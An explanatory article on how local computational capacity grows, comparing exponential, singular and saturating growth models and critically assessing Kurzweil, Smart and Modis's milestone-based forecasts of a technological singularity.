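# The accelerating growth of local computational capacity, and whether it saturates or explodes

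## What local computational capacity is, and two ways its growth could end

Local computational capacity is the amount of computation that one bounded system can perform, or that a fixed amount of space, time, energy, matter or money provides. It has grown enormously for more than a century, across several kinds of machine. The futurist John Smart's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) lists mechanical, electromechanical, vacuum-tube, transistor and integrated-circuit computers. Writers disagree about where this growth leads, partly because of terminology. Capacity is measured in several units, which can change independently, and writers use "local" in more than one way. "Asymptotic", a common word in this literature, can describe either a curve that flattens out or one that shoots upward.

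### Units of capacity

The simplest measure of a computer's capacity is the number of elementary operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, that it completes per second. In science and AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions and very large or small values. Figures are comparable only for the same kind of operation, because most chips perform many more operations per second on low-precision numbers than on high-precision ones.

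The other units divide that speed by the machine's price, mass or power use. For example, a machine might perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (a million billion), cost 10,000 dollars, weigh 20 kilograms and draw 1,000 watts. Its capacity would be 10¹⁵ operations per second per machine, 10¹¹ per dollar and 5 × 10¹³ per kilogram. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the machine would also perform 10¹² operations per joule. The per-dollar figure, with prices corrected for inflation, is called price-performance.

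These figures do not always rise together. Running the same chip at a higher clock speed gives more operations per second and more per dollar of purchase price, but usually fewer per joule, because the chip's power draw rises faster than its speed. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) starts from the point that a computation needs space, meaning memory, as well as time, so limits on memory density rule out some computations, just as limits on processing speed do. Some problems cannot be solved at any speed, including the halting problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether a program will ever stop.

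Writing about long-run acceleration often relies on the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, which resembles one of these units but measures something else. Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, separates the efficiency of computing (the space, time, energy and matter that a standard computation uses) from its density (how tightly the flows of energy and matter are concentrated in space and time). For energy density he uses a table of energy flows by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. The figure is 2 ergs per second per gram for the Sun, 900 for plants, 150,000 for a human brain and about 10¹¹ for a Pentium II processor of the 1990s. Smart interprets it as a capacity for learning, but that interpretation fails for modern engines, which score between 10⁵ and 10⁸, many of them higher than the brain. A new chip that weighed the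 same as the old one and did the same work on a tenth of the energy would score lower on Chaisson's scale, even though it performed ten times as many operations per joule.

### Local and total capacity

Suppose the world's computers consisted of one million identical chips. Replacing them with half a million chips of the same size but twice the speed would double local capacity while the world's total stayed the same. Making another million of the original chips instead would double the total without improving any chip.

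Making more of an existing chip usually makes each one cheaper, so operations per second per dollar can rise while operations per kilogram and per joule stay the same. Measured growth also depends on what counts as one machine. A hall full of linked chips is one machine for some purposes, and its owner can enlarge it by buying more chips. A record of the fastest machine in each year therefore reflects both better parts and bigger budgets.

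Other authors have used "local" differently. In 2001, Smart wrote of technological change in "our local environment", meaning the human world on Earth. The NASA chapter describes the leading edge of complexity as moving into ever smaller regions of space, from galaxies to special planets to cities to machines. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg calls a takeoff in capability local when it happens to one entity or a small group, and global when it happens to the whole economy.

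### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage each period, which means its doubling time is also constant. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples: a bank account that earns 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, and an economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor (1.03 for the economy). A doubling time of two years corresponds to growth of about 41% a year, which compounds as follows.

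| Years elapsed | Doublings | Growth factor | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 |

The last column gives the height of the curve on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means faster growth. The line bends downward when the growth rate falls and upward when it rises. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so a chart with room for the fortieth year would show the first thirty as almost flat, followed by an apparent sudden takeoff. The takeoff is an effect of the scale, because a chart drawn ten years earlier would have shown the same shape with the bend ten years earlier.

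Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over decades, and sources differ even on the best-known one in computing, Moore's law, a rule of thumb that goes back to the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Smart, in a 2001 essay, describes it as a doubling of circuit density every 18 to 24 months. Felten, at Princeton CITP, describes it as a doubling of the speed and capacity of computers every 18 months, or 60% a year. Chou writes in *Understanding the Singularity*, notes on a talk that Smart gave at Stanford in 2003, that computers become twice as fast for the same money every two years. Density, speed and price-performance are different quantities and may not double at the same rate. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months gives growth of about 10,000-fold, while doubling every 24 months gives only about 1,000-fold. Felten credits the rule with roughly fifty years of success,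 which at his rate makes 33 doublings and an increase of about ten billion times. Doubling every two years would have given an increase of about 34 million times over the same period.

### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely. Growth saturates when its curve approaches a horizontal asymptote, which acts as a ceiling. For example, if engineers halve the remaining distance to a physical limit every two years, they get to 50% of the limit, then 75%, then 87.5%, and keep improving without ever reaching it.

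If growth has a vertical asymptote, capacity increases without limit as a particular date approaches. Suppose that capacity doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into that period and gives no value for capacity at the end of it. This is singular growth, and the date is its finite-time singularity. Felten points out that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that shrinks to zero. The doubling time must also shrink fast enough for the successive doubling times to have a finite sum. Superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, does not always meet that condition. From here on, saturation means only the approach to a ceiling, and singular growth means only the approach to such a date.

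Exponential growth eventually passes any given ceiling, but it is finite on every date, so "singularity" is an awkward name for where it leads. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Yet the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the term, bases his forecast of a singularity by 2045 on a "law of accelerating returns", which the same work describes as an exponential trend. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". The rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time in only one of them, and he remarks that few people, if any, find that plausible. He does not think this disqualifies singular models, since such a model may fit present growth well and fail only near the critical date, when something the model omits takes over.

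Smart's phrase "locally asymptotic" refers to a ceiling, or horizontal asymptote, reached after very steep growth. In the NASA chapter he proposes a "law" (the quotation marks are his) of locally asymptotic computation, which holds that the trend toward denser and more efficient computing "must eventually reach an asymptote", a state as compact and efficient as physics allows. On his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but the leading edge keeps accelerating because it moves to a new technology each time. The combined curve looks like a J until no better technology remains, and then the acceleration saturates. He cites early work suggesting this could happen within hundreds of years.

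He was not consistent about it. About ten pages earlier in the same chapter, he writes that a chart of Chaisson's energy figures "appears effectively asymptotic today", meaning that the rise is so steep it looks vertical. The chart's time axis covers billions of years, so almost any recent growth would look vertical on it. According to Chou, Smart told his Stanford audience that science and technology were "growing asymptotically" and that computation was the only thing in the universe that does not slow down. These are a listener's notes, but they agree with the 2001 essay, where Smart called arguments from S-shaped curves "astonishingly irrelevant" to the growth of information processing as a whole. The ceiling seems to have become more important in his thinking later on. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) still includes it, and describes the move toward ever denser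 and more local complexity as ending, at its physical limit, in domains that resemble black holes.

### Computation and intelligence

Computation is a count of operations, while intelligence is what a system can achieve with them, so the two can grow at different rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and development, better software alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster, even if the hardware never improved. Intelligence would then grow rapidly without any increase in the machines' computational capacity.

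A forum post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, instead equates intelligence with the logarithm of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Each doubling of computation would then add the same amount of intelligence, so exponential growth in computation would produce only linear growth in intelligence. The post adds that a system's chance of success at any one task follows an S-shaped curve as its intelligence rises, so a smooth gain in intelligence can produce a fairly abrupt gain on a particular test.

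Intelligence might also have a ceiling of its own. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, reports a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, a system nears the best possible use of what it has, much as a ball can become only so round, and more computation would then add little. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, also propose an endpoint for machine intelligence, which they call Universal AI, but they expect a long continuum between human-level AI and that point. None of these proposals is established, and a forecast of intelligence based on operations per second depends on which of them is closest to the truth.

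The shape of the growth curve matters to AI forecasters because many of them treat computation as a main input, and a different curve changes their predicted dates much more than a small error in the growth rate does. A system that needs a thousand times today's capacity is twenty years away if capacity doubles every two years, less than four years away if doubling times shrink as described above, and permanently out of reach if the ceiling is below the capacity it needs.

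### Three positions

Predictions about this growth fall into three broad camps. Some writers expect saturation. Sandberg places Theodore Modis in this camp, who sees the supposed singularity as the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Others expect steady exponential growth, at roughly the same percentage rate as before. The third camp expects an explosion, in which better machines speed up the design of their successors and the growth rate itself rises. The mathematician I. J. Good described this as an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and expecting one does not require believing that anything becomes infinite.

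A writer can reject one of these positions without adopting another. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. If he is right, growth could still reach a ceiling or continue as a steady exponential. The positions can also apply to different periods. Smart expects an explosion followed by a ceiling.

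## The growth curves and what sets them apart

Most mathematical models of accelerating growth are built on a rule that gives the speed of growth for each level already reached. Let A stand for the growing quantity, here local computational capacity, and dA/dt for the speed at which it changes. The rule that economists and AI forecasters use most often is

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k scales the speed of growth. The exponent r, the returns parameter, determines how that speed changes with the level of capacity, A. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.41 at r = 0.5, 2 at r = 1, and about 2.3 at r = 1.2.

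Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A rises, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays the same if r is 1, and climbs without limit if r is above 1.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt, and add up both sides from the starting level A0. For every r except 1 the result is

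A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

When r is below 1, A grows as a power of time. It grows linearly at r = 0, as t² at r = 0.5 and as t³ at r = 2/3. Sandberg gives a physical example of cubic growth. A civilisation that spreads at close to the speed of light can reach a volume of space that grows as t³, so its total resources cannot grow faster than that for ever. For any r below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last, but A has no ceiling, so these diminishing returns are not saturation.

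At r = 1 the solution is the exponential A = A0e^(kt), where e is about 2.718. Its doubling time is 0.693/k at every level of A.

When r is above 1, the exponent 1−r is negative, and it helps to write the solution upside down:

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A0^(r−1) − (r−1)kt

Now the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date. The left-hand side can only be zero if A is infinite, so that date is the finite-time singularity:

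t∗ = A0^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones reach the same date in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writing φ for r−1. In terms of the time left, the curve is A = [k(r−1)(t∗−t)]^(−1/(r−1)), an inverse power of t∗−t, which makes it hyperbolic. At r = 2 it becomes A = 1/(k(t∗−t)). For that case, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting 1/A against time, because the hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at t∗. Physicists routinely plot diverging quantities this way.

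The curves in the following table all use a starting capacity of A0 = 1 and k = 0.69 a year, so they start at the same growth rate and differ only in r. With these values, the exponential case doubles once a year.

| r | First doubling (years) | Each further doubling takes | Growth of 1,024-fold (years) | Singularity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 41% longer | 90 | none |
| 1 | 1.00 | the same time | 10 | none |
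| 1.05 | 0.99 | 3.4% less time | 8.5 | 29 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 13% less time | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 50% less time | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the row for r = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite span because each takes 13% less time than the one before. The time left before the singularity is proportional to A^(−0.2), so doubling A multiplies it by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. Each doubling therefore uses up 13% of the remaining time. The doublings last 0.94 years, 0.82, 0.71, 0.62 and so on, and their total approaches 7.2 years. The first ten take three quarters of that time, and the next ten take three quarters of the rest. The earlier example of doubling times that halve, from two years to one year to six months, is the case r = 2.

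The date of the singularity is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1, because t∗ varies inversely with r−1. Halving r−1 from 0.05 to 0.025 moves the singularity from 29 years to 58. At first, the curve for r = 1.05 hardly differs from an exponential. It reaches a thousandfold gain after 8.5 years, compared with 10 for the exponential, and noisy data could hide that gap. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, studied what happens as r approaches 1 by writing the exponent as (n+1)/n. With k and the starting level set to 1, he got the solution (n/(n−t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it still occurs at a finite time for any exponent above 1. The formula becomes e^t only in the limit.

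The time left until the singularity can be written more simply as 1/((r−1)g), where g is the current growth rate, kA0^(r−1). In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) has r rise from 1 to 2 partway through. While human engineers of fixed ability design the machines, machine intelligence grows exponentially. He measures it, crudely, by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months. If humans start out 100 times ahead, the machines catch up in about ten years. The machines then take over the engineering, and he makes the speed of progress proportional to A². At the changeover, the growth rate is 0.46 a year, so the singularity follows after 1/0.46, or about 2.2 years.

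A tenfold error in the size of the initial gap would shift Kendiukhov's date by only about five years. The exponent matters more. If r were 1.2 and the growth rate at the handover were the same, the wait after the handover would be 11 years instead of two. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the exponential trend before the handover cannot be used to tell which rule will apply afterwards, because any of the rules can match that trend with a suitable k.

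An effective r above 1 can also come from two quantities that would not explode separately. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, machines do all the research. New ideas appear at a speed equal to the stock of capital times A^φ, where A is the stock of ideas, and capital grows at a speed set by A. Ideas and capital grow exponentially if φ = 0 and reach infinity on a finite date if φ is above 0. If the stock of capital were fixed, ideas would grow only as a power of time for any φ below 1. So an estimate of returns in one part of a system is not enough to tell how the whole system grows.

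### Between exponential and singular

In the power-law equation, growth faster than exponential always has a singularity. Other equations allow such growth without one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks which functions produce each kind of growth.

Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit. A singularity requires more. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

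t∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity on that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f must stay above zero as A grows, since growth would otherwise stall. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral gives the formula for t∗ derived above. For r = 1 or below, the integral is infinite.

The function A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, falls between the two thresholds. Its growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so the climb to infinity takes for ever. The solution is easiest to find by tracking the logarithm. Let u = log A. The speed of u is the growth rate of A, which is u itself, so u grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential:

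A = A0^(e^t)

This is doubly exponential growth, for a starting level above 1. (At exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and nothing grows, which is why Moravec used 1 + log A instead.)

Squaring the logarithm, so that f(A) is A(log A)², brings the singularity back. Under the same substitution, the speed of u is u², so u follows the r = 2 hyperbola and becomes infinite on a finite date, as does A. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) instead gives a triple exponential, still without a singularity, and Moravec found that the pattern continues as further logarithms are added. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

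The following selection is based on a longer table by Ord, with constants left out.

| f(A) | Shape of A over time | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t (straight line) | no |
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A√(log A) | e^(t²) | no |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t∗−t)) | yes |
| A^1.2 | 1/(t∗−t)⁵ | yes |
| A² | 1/(t∗−t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t∗−t) | yes |

The fourth row matches an example Ord uses as a warning. If a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, it grows as e^(0.05t²). This is superexponential but slower than doubly exponential growth, and it has no singularity, though a reader of the economic literature might mistake it for hyperbolic growth. Aghion and colleagues draw the same distinction in economic terms. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but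 are finite at every moment, while in a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite in finite time. They classify Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 as Type I and that of the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as Type II.

Singular growth can be slower than non-singular growth over any period that matters. The function f(A) = 0.69A(1 + log A) gives a doubly exponential curve that starts at the same level and growth rate as the curves in the first table. After four years, the exponential has grown 16-fold, the singular curve with r = 1.2 has grown 55-fold, and the doubly exponential curve has grown about 2.7 million-fold. The singular curve overtakes the doubly exponential one only in the last fraction of a second before t∗. The curve for e^A, at the bottom of the table, grows slowly for nearly all the time before its singularity and makes up the difference at the end.

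No value of r produces growth between exponential and singular, and even exponential growth needs r to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge. This makes growth in between look unlikely, but Ord replies that the result depends mostly on the choice of a power law. A rule like A log A could arise naturally if its two factors had different origins. His example is a population of A automated researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the population because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil made a similar case in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes. He argued that a network's value to each of its n users rises with log n, so its total value is n log n. He also rejected anything faster because he found infinite information too implausible.

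Neither example shows that real research behaves this way, and Ord concedes that a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of the gap. He takes the gap seriously mainly because improvement comes in steps of finite length. If a model's generation time cannot shrink towards zero, the model has no singularity, however steep f is.

### Adding a ceiling

Small changes to f, such as an added constant or a slight oscillation, usually don't change the type of growth. The exception is a change that makes f zero at some level, where growth stops.

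The best-known example is due to the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who argued that exponential growth must end as resources run out. He subtracted a term that is negligible when A is small and grows with the square of A:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

The percentage growth rate is now k(1 − A/K). It falls from k towards zero as A approaches the ceiling K. To solve the equation, follow 1/A instead of A. The gap between 1/A and 1/K shrinks at the constant rate k, which gives the logistic curve:

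A = K / (1 + (K/A0 − 1)e^(−kt))

With A0 = 1, k = 0.69 a year and a ceiling of one million, the exponential without a ceiling reaches 992 after ten years and the logistic curve reaches 991. After 20 years the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, and after 30 it is within about 0.1% of it. Capacity grows from a thousandth of the ceiling to almost all of it between years 10 and 30, but the first ten years of the curve show almost no sign that a ceiling exists.

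Yakovenko points out what happens if the sign of Verhulst's extra term changes from minus to plus. Let T stand for 1/k and S for the level at which the extra term is as large as the original one. The two solutions are then

- with a minus sign, S / (e^((t₀−t)/T) + 1), which levels off at S
- with a plus sign, S / (e^((t₀−t)/T) − 1), which becomes infinite at t₀

The saturating and exploding curves are both nearly exponential while A is far below S. When A is at 1% of S, the growth rate is 1% below the exponential rate on the saturating curve and 1% above it on the exploding curve. The term that distinguishes the curves is still too small to notice, so a long record of exponential growth is compatible with either a future ceiling or a future singularity.

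Hyperbolic growth can be damped in the same way. Ord does it by subtracting f(A)²/K from f(A), so that growth stops at the level where f(A) equals K. A simpler version multiplies the r = 2 equation by Verhulst's factor:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

Here the percentage growth rate is kA(1 − A/K). It rises until A reaches half the ceiling and then falls, so the same equation describes an explosion followed by saturation. With A0 = 1, k = 0.69 and a ceiling of 1,000, the growth rate climbs to about 250 times its starting value before it falls toward zero. The undamped curve would become infinite after 1.45 years. The damped curve is at about 184 on that date and comes within 1% of its ceiling less than a week later. Up to half the ceiling, the two curves reach each level within four days of each other.

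Growth can also peak and then decline instead of reaching a plateau. For human population, Yakovenko replaces the time left, t∗−t, with √((t∗−t)² + τ²), where τ is a cutoff time. The resulting curve stays close to the hyperbola while the singularity is many cutoff times away, and differs from it by only 2% at a distance of 5τ. Near the singularity date, growth slows, and the curve peaks and then falls.

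Other limits restrict the speed of growth rather than the level it can reach. If the percentage growth rate has a maximum, a superexponential curve turns into a steeper exponential. Ord thinks this is plausible for AI, given a minimum generation time. He sketches a history in which growth is exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines take over, continues as a much faster exponential, and finally levels off.

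A loss prevents a singularity only if it grows faster than the gain. Sandberg describes an equation for the growth of cities in which wealth creation scales with population to the power β, while the cost of maintenance scales with population itself. If β is below 1, maintenance eventually catches up with wealth creation and the city approaches a limiting size. If β is above 1, wealth creation outgrows maintenance, and a city that starts large enough to cover its costs is on course for a singularity. The equation's proponents expect such a city to hit a resource limit and collapse before reaching the singularity, unless innovation resets the conditions at ever shorter intervals.

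*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) contains a similar case. Capital grows at a rate proportional to capital raised to a power above 1, minus depreciation proportional to capital. Capital pays for computation, which speeds up the growth of machine intelligence. The proof uses a comparison based on Osgood's blow-up condition, so it doesn't need the exact path of any of these quantities. Anything that always grows at least as fast as a curve that reaches infinity in finite time must do so too. Depreciation does not prevent this, because it scales with a lower power of capital than the gain does.

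### How to read a singularity in a model

Like Sandberg, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy calls it a "strange corollary" of superexponential growth that the human system would go infinite in finite time. This follows for hyperbolic growth and other singular curves, but not for all superexponential growth. Some measures could also become infinite without anything strange happening, because of the scale used. For example, the average time between a machine's errors is infinite once it stops making any.

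Some economists have treated the infinity as a reason to rule such models out. Hakenes and Irmen, whose 2007 paper Sandberg discusses, require a plausible account of knowledge to avoid both infinite knowledge at a finite future date and zero knowledge at a finite past date. The first condition excludes r above 1. The second excludes r below 1, because those curves reach zero when traced backwards. Only r = 1 is left, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

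That argument would also rule out the curve with r = 0.5, A0 = 1 and k = 0.69, which reaches zero 2.9 years before the start when run backward. But this only means that the equation did not apply then. Anyone who accepts that a model can fail in the remote past must accept that it can also fail in the future. Sandberg replies to the argument that a singular model may fail only near the critical date, and he compares such models to theories of gravity, whose singularities mark the limits of the theory.

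According to Ord, users of singular models claim only that a hyperbola fits some substantial part of the path better than an equally simple alternative such as an exponential, and that it explains why growth is speeding up. The fit may cover a huge range of capability even if it covers only a short time. Kendiukhov adds that a vertical asymptote is a convenient way to represent a change of regime, and gives a less ambiguous date than definitions based on machines overtaking humans, which depend on how one measures intelligence. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity mainly as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour, which the finite size of the real system smooths out near the critical date.

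A singular model can therefore help predict when growth must change even if it can't predict how high capacity will go. At r = 1.2 in the worked example, capacity reaches a thousand times its starting level 1.8 years before t∗, a million times about five and a half months before, and a billion times six weeks before. Raising the ceiling from a million to a billion times the starting level postpones the end of the explosion by only four months, compared with ten years under exponential growth with the same start.

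This advantage disappears as r approaches 1. At r = 1.05 the singularity is 29 years away, but capacity passes a million times its starting level after 14.5 years and a billion times after about 19. If the ceiling is in that range, growth ends at least a decade before the formula's date.

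## The argument that computation grows ever faster

The idea that computing accelerates by its own logic comes mainly from Kurzweil and Smart, who both trace the acceleration back to long before the first computer. Their argument has four premises:

1. The leading systems in cosmic, biological and technical history appeared at shrinking intervals.
2. Each of these systems used space, time, energy and matter more densely and efficiently than the one before.
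3. Better computation speeds up the search for still better computation.
4. When one technology reaches its limit, another takes over.

If all four claims are true, local computational capacity should keep accelerating until it reaches the physical limits of density and efficiency. The claims about shrinking intervals and rising density describe the past. Feedback is a reason to expect both trends to continue, and the succession of technologies allows growth even after any one kind of machine reaches its limits.

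### Shrinking intervals

The evidence for shrinking intervals comes from lists of turning points. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis dates 28 "canonical" milestones, starting with the Big Bang. Most represent a cluster of events and are given the cluster's average date. According to Smart's NASA chapter, Kurzweil collected 15 accounts of the key events in Earth and human history to show that the events come faster and faster in all of them. Smart concedes that every compiler chose events subjectively, but he thinks the pattern is real because compilers who were at least partly independent all found it. The physicist Alexander Panov also listed 20 transitions in life and civilisation.

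Andrey Korotayev, a historian who models long-run growth, re-analysed both lists and found that a hyperbola fits each closely. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reports his fits and adds new ones. In Korotayev's fit to Modis's list, milestones arrive at a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) per year, where t is the calendar year. The wait for the next milestone is therefore a little under half the time left until 2029, or about 490 years in 1029 and about 49 years in 1929. The rate for Panov's list is 1.886/(2027 − t).

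| | Modis and Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 after the Big Bang | 20 |
| First entry | the Milky Way and first stars, 10 billion years ago | life, 4 billion years ago |
| Last entry | the internet and the human genome | the collapse of the Communist bloc |
| Singularity, earlier fit | 2029 | 2027 |
| Singularity, Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 years | 2016 ± 3 years |

The two new dates are 42 years apart, although the lists cover much the same history, and one of the dates had passed before the paper came out. Bellina and colleagues attribute this to the large statistical error and the choice of end point. Part of the gap also seems to come from a dating error. Modis counts in years before 2000, while Bellina and colleagues seem to have read the same figures as years before 2020, which puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970, about 20 years too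 late. Correcting this would move their date from 2058 to about 2038.

Bellina and colleagues also propose a cause. If new things come from combining existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things. They assume that larger combinations succeed less often, and derive dM/dt = νe^(βM), where M is the number of milestones so far and ν and β are constants. The milestone rate then follows a hyperbola, as it does in the fits.

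They consider the singularity that this equation produces an artefact of treating time as continuous. When they move forward one milestone at a time, they get the next milestones in about 2045 and 2065, the second of which is later than the supposed singularity. But each interval in this forecast (45 years, 30, 20, 13 and so on) is about two thirds as long as the one before, so the intervals have a finite sum. If the pattern continues, the milestones converge on a date around 2103. The singularity disappears only if the steps have a fixed length, such as one year.

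A more basic objection is that the compilers knew how history had turned out and picked the milestones that led to their own time. Panov lists the end of the Cold War alongside the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, though nobody can know yet whether it will matter on that scale. The lists also disagree about dates. Modis dates the Cambrian explosion to 430 million years ago and the control of fire to 325,000 years ago, while Panov dates them to 510 to 590 million and 600,000 to 700,000 years ago. Errors of this size hardly affect a curve that spans ten powers of ten, so a close fit is weak evidence of the list's quality.

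The way people remember history could produce the same curve. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of events, starting with the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before a convergence in about 2040. Each later event is half as far from the convergence as the one before it, give or take about 10%. He then warned that someone who wants to find such a pattern may notice the events that fit and ignore the others. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he suggests that people and history books may give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the period from four to eight. This would make the density of remembered events inversely proportional to their age, which is a hyperbola with its singularity at the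 present.

Real acceleration and fading memory therefore predict the same curve for a list made today, but different curves for older lists. If history really were converging on about 2030, a list compiled in 1900 should point to roughly the same date, whereas if memory explains the pattern, it should point to a date near 1900. Schmidhuber's remark that there has never been a shortage of prophets announcing the end is consistent with the memory explanation, but it does not test it.

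Modis considers the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and accepts that there is some truth in it. He replies that a handful of milestones of the highest importance, chosen from 700,000 years, would probably survive the passage of time. The six most recent milestones heavily influence his forecasts, and he argues that they cover too short a period for anyone to have forgotten an event of that rank. He also thinks it unlikely that recent decades contain a great milestone that people have yet to recognise, since they recognised most milestones at once. These arguments address forgetting, but they are weaker against the concern that people overrate recent milestones. People may have noticed the internet immediately and still be wrong to rank it with the first cells that had a nucleus. Errors in the last few entries matter most because the fits depend so much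 on them.

Another defence appears in the comments on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum post from about 2011. Its author points out that the early universe had no organic molecules, planets or civilisations, so the rise in complexity cannot be an artefact of sampling. A critic replies that a calendar listing every event as significant as the formation of a galaxy would have hundreds of sextillions of entries before life on Earth began. The author answers that galaxies count only once because further galaxies add no new complexity. He is right about the order in which things appeared, but the premise concerns the time between them, which their order does not determine.

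Records made at the time avoid much of the problem with memory. Bellina and colleagues include one such series, the number of United States patents since 1800. After a burst of growth that lasted until about 1860, patents grew exponentially rather than hyperbolically. Patents differ greatly in importance, so major inventions may not have kept the same pace. Still, this is the only technological series in their paper that nobody selected with hindsight, and it lacks the acceleration seen in the milestone lists.

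### Density and efficiency

Smart calls the second trend STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter. His example for space is the move from galaxies down to machines. For time, he compares signals in the brain, which travel at about 150 kilometres per hour, with electronic signals, which are roughly ten million times faster. For matter, he points to the tight folding of DNA in complex cells and the shrinking parts of computers.

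Smart adds an argument about energy to Chaisson's figures. He observes that each new kind of system uses weaker forces to hold or change its information. Atomic nuclei depend on the strong nuclear force, molecules on chemical bonds, cells on weaker attachments between molecules, brains on adjustable connections between neurons, and computers on small flows of electrons. Weaker bonds take less energy to change, so processing information can require less energy. He ends the sequence with a tentative stage, labeled "Post-Tech?", in which black holes might use gravity.

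The evidence is strongest within computing, where engineers can run the same calculation on an old machine and a new one. Comparing different kinds of system is much harder, because Smart's measure of efficiency requires a standard task, and there is no computation that a star, a plant, a city and a processor all perform. The trend in space also depends on which system he treats as the leading one at each stage, since a city is much larger than a brain and the networks that link cities cover the planet.

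Smart's figures for energy flow also support less than he claims. He writes that computers have about ten million times the energy flow per gram of human society, but his table gives 10¹¹ for computers and 5 × 10⁵ for society, a ratio of 200,000. From the larger ratio he infers that self-improving computers might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in 50 years. With the ratio from his table, it might take 2,500 years. Both estimates assume that energy flow measures the speed of learning, which is doubtful because engines also have a high energy flow per gram and do not learn.

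In the chapter, Smart calls his developmental account of the universe a "just so" story and says that models of STEM compression need to become much more quantitative and predictive. In 2021 he wrote that "we still don't have a science of that acceleration". The gains in electronics are well documented, but the idea that they belong to a single process, which also produced galaxies and cells and must continue, is conjecture.

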